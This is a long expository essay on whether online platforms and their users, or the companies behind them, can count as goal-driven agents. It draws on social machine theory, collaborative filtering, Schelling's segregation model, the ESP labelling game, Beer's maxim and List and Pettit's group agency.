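# Can an online platform be an agent? Individual choices and system-level goals in socio-technical systems

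## Platforms, participants and the two levels of behaviour

An online platform consists of the software, rules and screens through which large numbers of people interact, for example by selling things, posting videos, looking for work or arguing. Each participant has their own reasons for being there, but together their actions can produce steady effects that none of them has in mind. Computer scientists, philosophers and sociologists disagree about how to describe this. Some hold that the whole system can be an agent, meaning roughly something that chooses among actions to bring about an outcome. Others reply that the only agents are people and the companies they work for.

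One evening, a viewer with a dripping tap looks for a repair guide on a video site, where an uploader has posted a three-minute guide in the hope of finding an audience. The site's recommender system, the software that chooses which items to show each user, estimates how many minutes this viewer will probably spend on each candidate video and lists the highest estimate first. It estimates three minutes for the short guide and eight for a fourteen-minute rival that includes the story of the plumber's apprenticeship, so the rival is listed first. The viewer watches most of it, mends the tap, notices a video about tiling in the next slot, and goes to bed an hour later than she had planned. The uploader of the short guide sees that the longer one got the views and pads out his next video. After a year of such evenings, the site has longer videos and people spend more time on it. The viewer wanted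 a working tap, the uploader wanted viewers, and the software ranked videos by estimated viewing time. None of them had longer videos or later nights as a goal. The company that runs the site may have had a goal close to that, which is one reason it is harder than it seems to decide whether the platform is an agent.

### People as parts of a machine

Researchers call such an arrangement a *social machine*. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and Mark Fischetti gave the term its modern use in their 1999 book *Weaving the Web*, for processes in which "people do the creative work and the machine does the administration". *The Theory and Practice of Social Machines* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and colleagues, 2019) traces the phrase to the title of an 1846 pamphlet by Captain William Allen, who proposed to promote virtue in schools, regiments and prisons by having the members judge one another's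 conduct. The book also counts the Oxford English Dictionary as a social machine from 1857 onwards, because its compilers relied on volunteers who sent in examples of how people used words. Computers added scale and speed. During the violence that followed Kenya's disputed 2007 election, a website called Ushahidi went up within days, and witnesses who each knew only part of what was happening used it to build a shared map of the attacks by email and text message.

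Berners-Lee's division of labour has proved too strict. Smart and Shadbolt, in *Social Machines*, object that people often create things with the help of machines, and that the people in the system need not be the ones doing the creative work. They require only that people and technology make complementary contributions to a larger joint process. Sometimes the roles are even reversed, as in reCAPTCHA, where web users do clerical work by deciphering unclear text to prove that they are human. Shadbolt and colleagues, in *Characterising Social Machines*, the opening chapter of the 2019 book, conclude that a strict definition would be counterproductive because the technology and its uses change so fast. A loose definition is enough: a social machine is a system in which people and technical parts interact through a structured interface and together do a kind of work. The people who carry out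 some of the steps, knowingly or not, are its *participants*.

*On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) counts some familiar institutions as social machines. On an assembly line, it doesn't matter who fits the door, as long as they do it in the same way and in the same time. In a bureaucracy, which Max Weber compared to a machine, clerks pass standard forms along fixed routes and may not know what the office as a whole is doing. In both cases, a designer has broken a task into instructions and handed them out from the top. In an auction, nobody instructs the bidders to discover what a painting is worth. Each wants it cheaply, and the rules of bidding turn their separate attempts to buy it into a price. A recommender system resembles an auction in this respect, since viewers pick videos for their own reasons and their picks sort the catalogue for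 later viewers.

Researchers disagree about whether someone who only watches videos counts as a participant. Smart and Shadbolt observe that researchers do not seem to apply the term "social machine" to systems in which people browse without contributing. Shadbolt and colleagues see little gain in applying it even to reCAPTCHA, because its users never communicate with one another. Cristianini and Scantamburlo count YouTube viewers as participants, whether or not the viewers are aware of it. They seem to be right, at least about sites that learn from viewing records. A viewer gives such a site a record of what she clicked and how long she stayed, and without these records the software would have very little to rank by. This is still a thin sort of participation. Shadbolt and colleagues insist that people in a social machine are participants and never mere components because, unlike components,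 they can leave or use the system for their own purposes.

### How past choices become the next recommendation

The viewer's record matters to other viewers because of a technique called *collaborative filtering*, which uses the past choices of people with similar records to predict what one person will choose. As a simple example, suppose a site has four viewers and the software has to find something new for one of them, Anna.

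| Viewer | Has watched | Similarity to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | tap repair, drain repair | |
| Ben | tap repair, drain repair, tiling | 2/3 |
| Chloe | tap repair, football | 1/3 |
| Dev | football, cooking | 0 |

The software first calculates a similarity score for two viewers by dividing the number of videos they have both watched by the number of different videos that either of them has watched. Anna's score is 2/3 with Ben, 1/3 with Chloe and 0/4 with Dev. Then, for each video that Anna has not seen, the software adds up the scores of the people who have watched it. Tiling gets 2/3, from Ben. Football gets 1/3 from Chloe and nothing from Dev. Cooking gets nothing. So tiling goes to the top of Anna's list, although football has twice as many viewers.

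If Anna clicks on it, her record becomes identical to Ben's. Their similarity rises to 1, Chloe's drops to 1/4, and whatever Ben watches next will go to the top of Anna's list. A successful recommendation therefore changes the data the software uses to compute the next one. Ben unknowingly supplied the link between taps and tiles, which no programmer had written as a rule. This is why, as Cristianini and Scantamburlo point out, such a system can deal sensibly with products and users that did not exist when its designers built it.

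Large sites use trained models instead of this arithmetic. The models use much more data than a list of titles, including how long each viewing lasted and which suggestions the viewer ignored. But they still draw on what many other people did before.

### From individual choices to collective outcomes

The behaviour of Anna, Ben and the others is the *micro level* of this social machine, and the behaviour of the whole is its *macro level*. Sociologists call the question of how the two connect the micro-macro problem, and they were debating it long before recommender systems existed. *The Micro-macro link* (1987), a volume edited by Jeffrey Alexander and others, grew out of a 1984 conference of German and American theorists in Giessen. Its opening chapter, *From Reduction to Linkage* (Giesen and Alexander, 1987), already took what it called the long view of the debate. Sociologists never fully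 agreed on the terms. Greve et al. (2008) find at least three prominent meanings of "macro" in the literature, one of which refers only to size.

The best-known picture of the problem is a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman. *Micro-Macro Models in Sociology* (Raub and Voss, 2017) discusses its antecedents. The diagram has two levels. A social condition, at the top left, shapes the circumstances and beliefs of individuals on the lower level. These lead the individuals to act, and their actions jointly produce a new social condition, at the top right. An arrow straight from the old condition to the new one would leave out how the change came about. On the video site, today's ranking determines what appears on the viewer's screen. She clicks according to what is there and what she is looking for, and the clicks of a million viewers together produce tomorrow's ranking.

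The last step, from individual actions back up to a social outcome, is the hard one. Sometimes the connection is easy to follow. Scientific American's *The Web Turns 20* gives the example that if enough buyers praise an exercise bike's built-in heart-rate monitor in online reviews, future bikes will probably have one, though each reviewer was only describing a bike. In other cases, the outcome is very different from anything the individuals prefer.

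The economist Thomas Schelling published the standard demonstration in 1971. He placed residents of two colours on a board with some vacant squares. Each resident considers only the adjacent squares, at most eight, and moves to a vacant square if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours share its colour. Every resident would be content in a mixed neighbourhood, yet from a random start the residents usually end up in large blocks of a single colour. When one resident leaves, the neighbours of the same colour have one fewer neighbour like them, so some may fall below a third and leave as well.

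The separation on Schelling's board is an *emergent pattern*, a regularity at the macro level that arises from what the individuals do. Such a pattern can be sharp and lasting without being intended or being a goal. The blocks form again if the residents are scrambled, which can make separation look like the board's goal, but a different starting layout shows that it isn't. Suppose the residents are laid out in strict alternation, like the squares of a chessboard, with the few vacancies far apart and away from the edge. A resident in the middle has about half like neighbours, one at the edge has two out of five, and one in a corner has one out of three. Nobody falls below a third, so nobody moves, and the colours stay mixed. A system that chose its actions for the sake of separation would have to leave that arrangement, but nothing on the board measures how separate the colours are or acts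 on such a measurement.

Unlike the board, the video site contains something that estimates an outcome, minutes watched, and chooses among actions by that estimate. This is a reason to call some part of the site goal-driven, though it does not yet establish which part. Here, "goal-driven" means choosing according to expected outcomes and doing better than chance at reaching one.

### Four candidates and three meanings of "goal"

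When people say that a video platform "wants" to keep them watching, "platform" could mean at least four things. It could be the software alone, which takes in viewing records and produces ranked lists. It could be the software and its users, in which case Ben's taste in home improvement is as much a part of the agent as the code is. It could be the company, which has managers, a bank account and the power to rewrite the code. Or it could be all of these as a single system, including the engineers and the viewers.

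Much of the disagreement about platforms comes from switching between the software, the software with its users, and the company. Cristianini and Scantamburlo write that most recommender and marketplace systems have the goal of raising clicks, sales or profits, and that none of the human participants shares it. This is plausible for the software with its users, but false if the company's staff also count as participants, because some of them are employed to raise those figures. A more consequential mistake is to argue that because nobody steers what millions of users and an algorithm jointly produce, the company cannot be held responsible for it. The premise is about the software with its users, but the conclusion is about the company. It helps to use *platform* for the software, rules and interface, *the platform with its users* for the whole social machine, and *the company* for the firm.

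"Goal" is just as ambiguous. The *designers' intention* is what the people who built the system hoped it would do, such as help viewers find videos they enjoy. The *coded objective* is the quantity the software is written or trained to increase, such as predicted watch time. The *observed goal* is the outcome the system reliably brings about across changing conditions, whatever anyone intended. These three can differ widely. Cristianini and Scantamburlo take an example from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. University rankings began as a way to make universities more accountable to the public. Their formulas combine proxies, including the number of highly cited researchers. Universities responded by hiring "ranking managers" and bending internal rules to raise their scores, and prestige became an end in itself. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of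 Humans and Machines*, find that digital technologies in general can also depart from their designers' plans. People adopt, resist and repurpose what designers give them, and social media built for keeping in touch have become infrastructure for political mobilisation.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo conclude too much from cases like these. They adopt the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does", and hold that it is pointless to separate intended from unintended consequences in a control system. On this view, if credit scores were introduced to streamline bank decisions and ended up changing how consumers behave, then regulating consumers is the purpose of credit scoring. By the same rule, the purpose of Schelling's board would be separation, and the purpose of an old light bulb would be warmth. An effect should be called an observed goal only if the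 system keeps producing it when circumstances change, and does so by other means when the usual ones fail. Credit scoring might pass that test, but the fact that it altered people's behaviour does not show that it would.

There are three main views on what the agent is. Cristianini and Scantamburlo hold that a platform and its users can together form one agent, with a goal that the users need not share and cannot control. A second view, which draws on the theory of group agents developed by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, is that the agent is the company, an organised group with its own judgements and aims, and the platform is its instrument. A third, which goes back to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, is that a platform is an agent to the extent that we can predict its behaviour better by ascribing beliefs and aims to it than by describing it in other ways.

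## The case that a platform and its users form one goal-driven agent

Cristianini and Scantamburlo gave the name *autonomous social machine* to a system that pursues its own goal through the actions of people who may know nothing about it. They developed the idea with the philosopher James Ladyman in *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, where they ask whether a social machine can be intelligent. Under their modest definition, a system is intelligent if it makes its own informed choices that serve a goal, whatever it is made of. An ant colony that moves its nest to a good site qualifies, as does a robot that finds its way to a destination.

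### From three definitions to one agent

Cristianini and colleagues define an *agent* as any system that can act to change at least one thing in its surroundings. Usually it could have acted differently, probably with a different result. Organisms, artefacts and organisations can all be agents on this definition. An agent is *autonomous* if its own internal states determine what it does, in a way that depends on its past and present interactions with its surroundings. It is *heteronomous* if an outside controller chooses its actions, as a driver does for an excavator.

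An autonomous agent is *goal-driven* if its behaviour can be modelled as choosing actions by their expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The agent need not choose perfectly, as long as it does better on average than random choice at bringing about some outcome. That outcome then counts as its goal.

Suppose a video site can show a viewer either football highlights or a lecture. She has a 50% chance of clicking on the highlights, which she would watch for four minutes, and a 10% chance of clicking on the lecture, which she would watch for thirty. The highlights therefore average two minutes of viewing each time they are shown, and the lecture averages three. A site that chooses by expected viewing time shows the lecture, even though fewer viewers will click on it. A site that chooses between them by coin toss averages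 two and a half minutes per viewer, so any site that shows the lecture more than half the time gains more viewing time than it would by choosing at random.

On these definitions, the recommender system of a large video site easily counts as autonomous and goal-driven. It acts on its surroundings, since what people watch depends partly on what it shows them. It chooses videos using its own internal states, built up from viewing records, and no editor decides which videos will trend. Its choices also fit the model of a system trying to raise clicks and viewing time.

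In the last step of the argument, Cristianini and colleagues bring in the users and locate the intelligence "neither in the algorithm nor in the participants" but in the way they interact. They compare users to ants, which coordinate by leaving marks that other ants respond to. Biologists call this *stigmergy*, and it lets a colony do complicated things without any ant in charge. When Anna clicks on a tiling video, she leaves such a mark, and the site uses it when choosing what to show the next person. In much the same way, a spam filter may discard a message because thousands of strangers have discarded similar ones, so no single person made the decision and the code alone could not have produced it.

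### Who chooses the actions

A social machine can be autonomous or heteronomous at two levels, that of its participants and that of the whole system. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, is heteronomous at both. A customer who needs a million photographs labelled posts the job with instructions, a time limit and a price. Workers follow the instructions for pay and may not know what the labels are for, and the system as a whole carries out the customer's order. On YouTube, by contrast, both the viewers and the recommender system make their own choices.

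This verdict on Mechanical Turk depends on leaving the customer out. Cristianini and colleagues say that an excavator is heteronomous but that an excavator together with its driver is autonomous. By the same reasoning, Mechanical Turk together with its customer is autonomous. Where the system's boundary is drawn matters just as much for YouTube. If the system includes the staff who choose the objective and rewrite the code, it is more obviously under its own control, but it also closely resembles a company.

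An eBay auction is their example of a system whose goal conflicts with the goals of its participants. The auction's goal, they say, is to find the person who will pay the most, while each bidder wants to hide how much they would pay and to pay as little as possible. Suppose three people want a lamp and would pay up to £60, £45 and £30. As the price rises, the third drops out at £30 and the second at £45, and the first gets the lamp for a little over £45. The auction has found the person who would pay the most, but it hasn't revealed the most she would have paid.

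It is less clear that the auction is an agent. It applies one fixed rule, accepting a higher bid, and nothing in it estimates the results of different actions and picks among them. If the two keenest bidders agree beforehand that one will stay away, the lamp goes for £30 and nothing in the auction corrects for this. It is more like a sieve, which also sorts things far better than chance. eBay as a whole, with its recommendations and anti-fraud measures, is a better candidate than any single auction.

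Wikipedia is a harder case because its editors, who have private motives like YouTube's viewers, also debate and revise the guidelines that govern their editing. Cristianini and Scantamburlo call it a kind of hybrid, because the editors' behaviour does not come from a utility function belonging to the system. For a system to be autonomous, they also require that its participants be unable to determine its overall behaviour.

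This requirement fits poorly with the idea that an autonomous system acts under its own control. If the editors are parts of Wikipedia, then the rules they make come from inside Wikipedia, and it should be more autonomous than YouTube, whose objective comes from the company's staff. Wikipedia also meets the requirement if it means only that no individual participant should be in control, as Cristianini and Scantamburlo put it elsewhere. Wikipedia differs from YouTube in that its participants can discuss and change its purpose, and it seems odd to count this against its being an agent.

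### A game that labels pictures

A guessing game is the clearest example of a gap between what participants want and what the whole achieves. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) presented a way to identify what was in the pictures on the web, which computers at the time could not do reliably. In the ESP game, a server pairs two strangers at random and shows both the same picture. Neither can see what the other types. They score points when both have typed the same word, then move on to another picture, and they have two and a half minutes to get through as many as they can.

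The picture is all that the two players have in common, so the easiest way to match is to type something that is in it, even though the rules do not ask anyone to describe it. The word they agree on becomes a label for the picture and also a *taboo word*, which later pairs may not use for that picture. If the first pair agrees on "dog", the next has to find something else, such as "leash". Once a picture has so many taboo words that pairs keep giving up on it, the server takes it out of the game.

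Between August and December 2003, 13,630 people played and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. The labels were good. Von Ahn and Dabbish asked fifteen people who had not played to judge twenty pictures with six labels each. On average, they said they would use about five of the six words to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and they hardly ever found an unrelated word. The twenty pictures came from the minority that had collected more than five labels, so the test does not cover pictures on which pairs seldom agreed.

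A much larger number has attached itself to the game. Cristianini and Scantamburlo write that von Ahn and Dabbish found that 5,000 people can annotate more than 400 million images in a month, and Cristianini and colleagues say that experiments showed it. No experiment did. The figure is a projection, and the working is simple. An average pair produced 3.89 labels a minute, and 5,000 people make 2,500 pairs. Over 31 days, that gives

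2,500 × 3.89 × 60 × 24 × 31 ≈ 434 million labels,

or about one word for each of the 425 million images that Google then had in its index. The calculation assumes that 5,000 people are playing at every hour of the day and night. The actual game had only 350,000 pictures in it. Google took out a licence in 2006 and ran its own version, which, according to EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013), it closed in 2011.

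The argument does not depend on the 400 million, because even at the smaller scale, people who wanted points produced a catalogue of labelled pictures without needing to care about it. The harder question is whether the game pursued the catalogue as a goal or merely produced it. Without taboo words, it would be hard to call the game goal-driven, since every pair could type "dog" for the same picture of a dog. The taboo words make each round depend on what earlier rounds achieved, which pushes the game and its players together towards labels they haven't yet produced.

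Cheating is a better test, because it blocks the usual way of getting good labels. If thousands of players agreed on a website to type "a" for every picture, they would score highly and the labels would be worthless. Von Ahn and Dabbish proposed watching for a sudden drop in the time pairs took to agree, then matching players with recordings of earlier games, where typing "a" would fail. With this defence, the game goes back to producing good labels after a disturbance. The players have no interest in restoring the labels. The designers built in the correction, so it is fair to credit the system with the goal only if the designers and their software count as part of it.

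Cristianini and colleagues seem to notice the difficulty. They say that the game as a whole "can be made autonomous very easily" if the server chooses players and pictures to get as many pictures labelled as possible. This implies that the game is not quite autonomous when the server picks both at random.

### How low is the bar?

A thermostat meets these definitions, which is an obvious complaint about them. It senses the temperature, has two possible actions, and keeps a room near 20 degrees far better than choosing between them at random would. Cristianini and colleagues give the thermostat as a classical example of an autonomous agent, and Cristianini and Scantamburlo list it among goal-driven systems, so they intend a broad category with thermostats at one end.

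The phrase "some outcome" is a bigger problem for this test than the thermostat is. The site that has to choose between the lecture and the football does better than random at gaining minutes if it shows the lecture 51 per cent of the time, and better than random at gaining clicks if it shows the football 51 per cent of the time. Only a site that shows each exactly half the time has no goal by this test. Almost any uneven pattern of choices beats chance at something, so an observer who picks the outcome afterwards will always find one. The test is useful only if the observer names the outcome beforehand or checks that the system keeps to it when conditions change.

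Cristianini and colleagues take their notion of purpose from a 1943 essay that was more demanding, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to a wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and admitted that this was vague. They did not think that every machine qualified. A torpedo that seeks its target does, but a clock does not, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition, even though the clock is orderly and its maker had a purpose.

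They reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled by *negative feedback*, in which a system measures how far it is from the goal and uses the difference to correct itself. The thermostat passes this test too, but the site with a slight tendency to show football passes only if something in it detects a shortage of clicks and responds.

A real recommender system gives a mixed result. When it learns from viewing time, it compares the minutes it predicted with the minutes people watched, and adjusts its model to reduce the error. This negative feedback makes its predictions more accurate. But the aim of getting people to watch more has no final condition, because no amount of viewing would be enough. The site also produces positive feedback when it recommends a popular video more often, so that more people watch it and it becomes more popular still. As Rosenblueth and colleagues point out,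 positive feedback adds to a signal and does not correct it.

Cristianini and colleagues deal with part of this by allowing that a system can pursue a goal by maximising something as well as by holding it steady. This is reasonable, since a firm that always seeks more profit has a goal even though it will never reach a final condition. But the 1943 essay then supports their view less than the shared vocabulary suggests, because a recommender system may count as goal-driven for them without being the kind of self-correcting device that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had in mind.

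The claim is informative even though the definitions of an agent are easy to meet. If a thermostat pursues 20 degrees, you can predict that the heating will come on when you open a window. Likewise, if a video site pursues viewing time, it will find another way to keep people watching when one stops working. For example, if people tire of plumbing videos, it will offer them something else. But the three definitions don't imply that an agent is to blame for what it does. Nobody blames a thermostat for a gas bill, and blaming a more complicated agent would take a separate argument.

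### Are the users inside the agent?

The software of a video site meets all three definitions without its users. It acts on viewers, chooses according to its own stored states, and gains more viewing minutes than chance would. The viewers are then the surroundings in which it acts. If they are all part of the agent instead, the minutes they spend watching are events within it, like digestion in an animal, and it is no longer obvious what the agent acts on. It could still act on something outside, such as the advertisers' money, but a site choosing what a viewer will watch is no longer a simple example of an agent acting on its surroundings.

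Perhaps the best way to defend the claim is to count the same person as part of the agent at some times and part of its environment at others. When the site picks a video for Anna, she is part of the environment, and Ben, whose earlier choices determined the pick, is part of the agent's mechanism. When the site later picks a video for Ben, their roles may be reversed. This fits the comparison with ants, since each ant both leaves marks and follows them.

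Even so, Ben may have closed his account by the time Anna saw the video about tiling. The software's record of what he did is enough to explain why she saw it. His continued presence matters only over a longer period. New videos arrive every day, tastes change, and a system that ranks by past choices will get steadily worse if nobody makes new choices. So there is a good case for counting users as parts of whatever adapts over months, but a poor one for counting them as parts of whatever chose one video on one evening.

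The claim is stronger for the ESP game, where the intelligence, in the sense of the ability to recognise a dog, belongs to the players. If they all leave, the game can still replay recordings of them, but it cannot get a new label from two recordings.

### Where does the goal come from?

Cristianini and colleagues say that a designer outside the agent normally sets its goal, and that this does not reduce the agent's autonomy. For example, all eels tend to migrate to the Sargasso Sea, but each eel chooses its own actions on the way. They later say that an autonomous agent's purpose cannot be derived from its designer's intentions, because the system's emergent behaviour reveals it. Cristianini and Scantamburlo add that the quantity a system rewards can drift, so that the system encourages things its designers never wanted.

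These statements are compatible if they are about different things. The company can fix the coded objective, such as minutes watched, while the observed goal can still depend on how millions of viewers and uploaders respond. The observed goal can therefore drift even when nobody changes the code. Cristianini and Scantamburlo give the example of a scheme that rewards the top ten per cent of a group. If a site pays a bonus to the tenth of its uploaders whose videos keep people watching longest, the threshold rises as they all try harder. Under the same rule, a video that earned a bonus last year earns nothing now. Cristianini and Scantamburlo think this has happened in their own profession, where scoring has led many researchers to put the number of their publications above the quality.

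But the argument for YouTube has a gap. Cristianini and colleagues attribute two goals to the recommender system, clicks and expected watch time, based on a 2016 paper by Google engineers. That paper is good evidence of the coded objective. However, if a system's purpose is what its behaviour reveals, the engineers' account of what they built cannot settle what that purpose is. Someone would have to observe what the site and its users repeatedly bring about.

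### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

The maxim that Cristianini and his co-authors take from Stafford Beer is meant to fill this gap. *Anthony Stafford Beer*, a collection of his sayings, gives a longer version from his 1985 book *Diagnosing the System for Organizations*, in which he adds that it is pointless to credit a system with a purpose that it "constantly fails" to achieve. Beer advised organisations for a living, and he probably needed such a rule because an organisation can defend a failing scheme for years by repeating what the scheme is for. According to the encyclopedia entry *Stafford Beer*, he offered the maxim as "a better starting point in seeking understanding" than the usual attributions of good intention. Starting from what a system does is sensible advice, but it is a much stronger claim that whatever the system does is its purpose.

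The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the stronger claim in April 2025, in an essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) also released. If Beer were right, he argued, a cancer hospital would exist to cure two-thirds of its patients, and New York's buses would exist to emit billions of pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure everyone and often fails. The buses run to carry people, and the carbon dioxide is a side effect.

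Many readers defended Beer, and Alexander answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (POSIWID is the usual abbreviation of the maxim). The most common defence was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agreed that this was worth considering, but he objected to using the maxim to assert that a hidden purpose exists, because the task may simply be hard or the system may be a compromise between people who want different things.

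Charles Lehman defended only the negative half, that a system's purpose cannot be something it constantly fails to do. Alexander replied with the example of Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. If we assume its purpose is to keep them out, we can expect it to question security staff and intercept messages, but if we rule out that purpose because of the failures, we have no idea what to expect. This seems to answer Lehman decisively, because a system's attempts can reveal its goal even when they fail.

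Other readers said that the maxim was never about intentions. One described it as a rule for treating a system as a *black box*, where an observer records its outputs and ignores what anyone says it is for. Alexander accepted this as a method for specialists, but he saw no reason for other people to ignore evidence about what the designers were trying to do. Another reader, Jared Peterson, cited the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that one should deduce a system's purpose from its behaviour. On Peterson's reading, some systems work towards ends that nobody chose, and they adapt and continue when people resist them. Alexander conceded this, at least for an "un-designed system with no humans in it".

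This concession is an awkward fit for a platform with its users, since the system is full of humans and engineers designed part of it. But Peterson's point about pushing back applies whether or not a system has a designer, and it amounts to the test for an observed goal that Beer's maxim lacks. The definition of a goal-driven agent also fits the hospital better than the maxim does. A hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients does far better than chance, so curing them can be its goal despite the failures. Cristianini and colleagues themselves distinguish goals from side effects, which the maxim is supposed to rule out, when they write that YouTube's catalogue becomes better annotated "as a side effect" of its recommendations.

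Their argument would be stronger without Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. After a year on the video site, the videos are longer, people stay up later and total viewing time has risen. The maxim counts all three as the site's purpose, but software that ranks by expected viewing time promotes only the third. If uploaders switched to one-minute clips, the software would not try to bring the long videos back. It would show thirty clips in a row if that kept people watching. And if all the viewers started watching at breakfast instead, it would do nothing to restore the late nights.

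## The case that the agent is the company and the platform its instrument

The software on the video site ranks videos by expected viewing time because somebody at the company decided that it should. The engineers could have trained it to predict which videos people would still be glad they had watched the next morning, and they could retrain it now. Anyone who finds this significant has little reason to look for an agent made of code and a million viewers, because the company, which has an office, a board and a bank account, is a more familiar candidate. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) explains how an organisation of that kind can be an agent.

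### What an agent has to have

For List and Pettit, an agent represents how things are, has motivations about how they ought to be, and can act when the two differ. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives the example of believing that there is tea in the kitchen, wanting tea, and going to get some. A company can fit this pattern, unlike a sieve, which represents nothing. Suppose a company's surveys lead it to believe that young viewers are leaving for a rival with shorter videos. It wants to keep them, so it builds a page of short videos.

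Outsiders have to infer a company's beliefs from patterns in what it does, because they cannot observe the beliefs directly. Such a pattern can be accidental, so Pettit, in his 2014 chapter *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, wants it to hold across different situations and when different internal arrangements produce it.

A robot that stands fallen bottles upright on a table may just be swinging its arm if it succeeds only when a bottle falls in one particular spot. If it goes wherever the bottle is, and pushes with its left arm when a chair blocks the right, the pattern of behavior holds across situations. If it still rights bottles after a mechanic has replaced its motors and rewritten part of its program, the pattern also doesn't depend on one exact internal arrangement.

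Suppose that a woman watches the table through a camera and steers the robot by radio. It still rights every bottle. But if she stops steering, the bottles stay down, and she could make the robot knock them over without changing anything in it. The robot's own organisation does not sustain the pattern of righting bottles. Pettit does not count a system as an agent if someone controls it remotely like this, however purposeful it looks.

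Most large companies do well on both tests. When advertising revenue falls, a company tries subscriptions. When its chief executive resigns and a third of the staff leave, their replacements keep seeking revenue. A shell company that only signs what its owner gives it fails for the same reason as the steered robot.

### Three consistent directors and an inconsistent board

To have beliefs of its own, a company has to resolve disagreements among its directors. If the directors settle each one by a vote, the company may end up with beliefs that contradict one another.

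Suppose three directors are considering the page of short videos. They agree that the company should launch it if viewers want short videos (p) and advertisers will pay to appear in them (q), but not otherwise.

| Director | p: viewers want them | q: advertisers will pay | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | yes | yes | yes |
| Boris | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

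Each director's views are consistent. Boris thinks the advertisers will stay away, and Carla thinks the viewers will, so both reject "p and q". But the majority verdicts are that viewers want short videos, that advertisers will pay, and that these two claims are not both true. A board that accepted all three verdicts would have reasons both for and against launching the page. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*.

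The board could try a stricter rule and accept a claim only when all three directors accept it and reject it otherwise. This gives consistent judgments for the votes in the table, since the board would reject p, q and "p and q". But suppose the board also has to judge whether at least one of p and q is true, and all three directors think so. The board would then hold that at least one of the claims is true while rejecting each of them.

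List and Pettit argue that no plausible rule for settling each issue by a simple count of the members' views on it will reliably keep a group's judgements consistent. Letting Asha decide everything would keep the board's judgements consistent, but they would then just be Asha's.

One solution is the *premise-based procedure*, under which the directors vote only on p and q and derive the rest by logic. The board then accepts "p and q" and launches the page, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

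Suppose instead that Boris had agreed with Carla on both questions, expecting the advertisers to pay and the viewers to stay away. He would still reject "p and q", so the directors would still be two to one against that claim. But the board would now reject p by two to one, and there would be no launch. The board's decision differs between the two cases even though each director's opinion on whether to launch is the same.

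The board's judgement still *supervenes* on the directors' opinions, meaning that it cannot change unless at least one of their opinions does, but it doesn't follow them issue by issue. List and Pettit say that a group agent has to develop "a mind of its own" in this sense. They reject the idea of a mysterious collective force, such as Rousseau's general will.

The procedure is open to abuse. Boris opposes the launch, and if he expects Asha and Carla to vote as they do in the table, he can stop it by pretending to doubt p. The board then finds, by two to one, that viewers do not want short videos, though only Carla believes this. Knowing Boris's strategy would help more in predicting this verdict than thinking of the board as weighing evidence. This is a good reason to be careful about inferring a group's beliefs from its votes. But it doesn't show that the board made no judgement, because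 the company will now act on the verdict and drop the page.

On Pettit's theory, individuals form a group agent by undertaking to reason together as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that it is hard to see how they could take this step collectively unless they were already an agent. Companies seem to avoid this problem because the founders can each sign the articles of association as individuals, and the articles set out how the board will make decisions from then on. The viewers of a video site also accept its terms individually, but those terms bind each viewer to the company and give the viewers no way to decide anything together.

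### Why nobody can hold the bond market to a promise

You can usually tell that a dog is after a ball by watching it run around a garden. Pettit calls this evidence of interaction with the impersonal environment. People also provide another kind of evidence when they deal with one another, for example by making and keeping an agreement. Pettit argues that, in practice, only this interpersonal evidence can establish that a group is an agent.

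A company can plausibly be seen as a single agent. If a customer signs a contract with it, complains when the goods are late, and gets an apology and a refund, she has dealt with one party throughout, even if five employees handled her calls. Someone watching the company's office from across the street would only see people typing, and might see much the same in a building full of unconnected freelancers.

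Pettit regards the bond market as only a network of traders, not a party of this kind, though journalists sometimes write that it "demands" spending cuts and "punishes" finance ministers who borrow too much. A minister could hold a bank to an agreement to lend to her at four per cent. But if she makes the spending cuts and her government's borrowing costs rise anyway, she has nobody to reproach, because nobody promised her anything on the market's behalf.

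Pettit (2023) divides group agency into five elements: purposive flexibility, individual acquiescence, authorising a voice, constructing a voice and having a capacity for commitment. The company behind the video site seems to have all of them. It changes its methods when they stop working. Its employees mostly go along with decisions they would not have made themselves. They let certain people speak for the company, and procedures such as those of the board help keep what those people say coherent. The company can also commit itself, for instance by contracting to pay uploaders a share of the advertising money.

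The software and its users together have the flexibility, but perhaps nothing else on the list. Nobody has asked the viewers to go along with a joint decision, and nobody has the right to speak for the viewers and the ranking model together. If the man who posted the three-minute guide to dripping taps complains that the site favours long videos, anyone who replies will be speaking for the company.

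The viewers do not even share an aim the way a hunting party does. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) explains the difference with an example from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. When a storm breaks and people run to the same shelter, each is seeking shelter separately. Hunters who agree to go after an antelope have a common aim, and each has a role in achieving it. A million people watching videos are much more like the people in the storm.

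Wikipedia was a doubtful case for Cristianini and Scantamburlo because its editors can revise their own rules. Pettit's criterion is whether a group can form judgements and hold itself to them, and by that criterion the same fact makes those editors a much better candidate than YouTube's viewers. The disagreement between them is partly about what sort of agent to look for.

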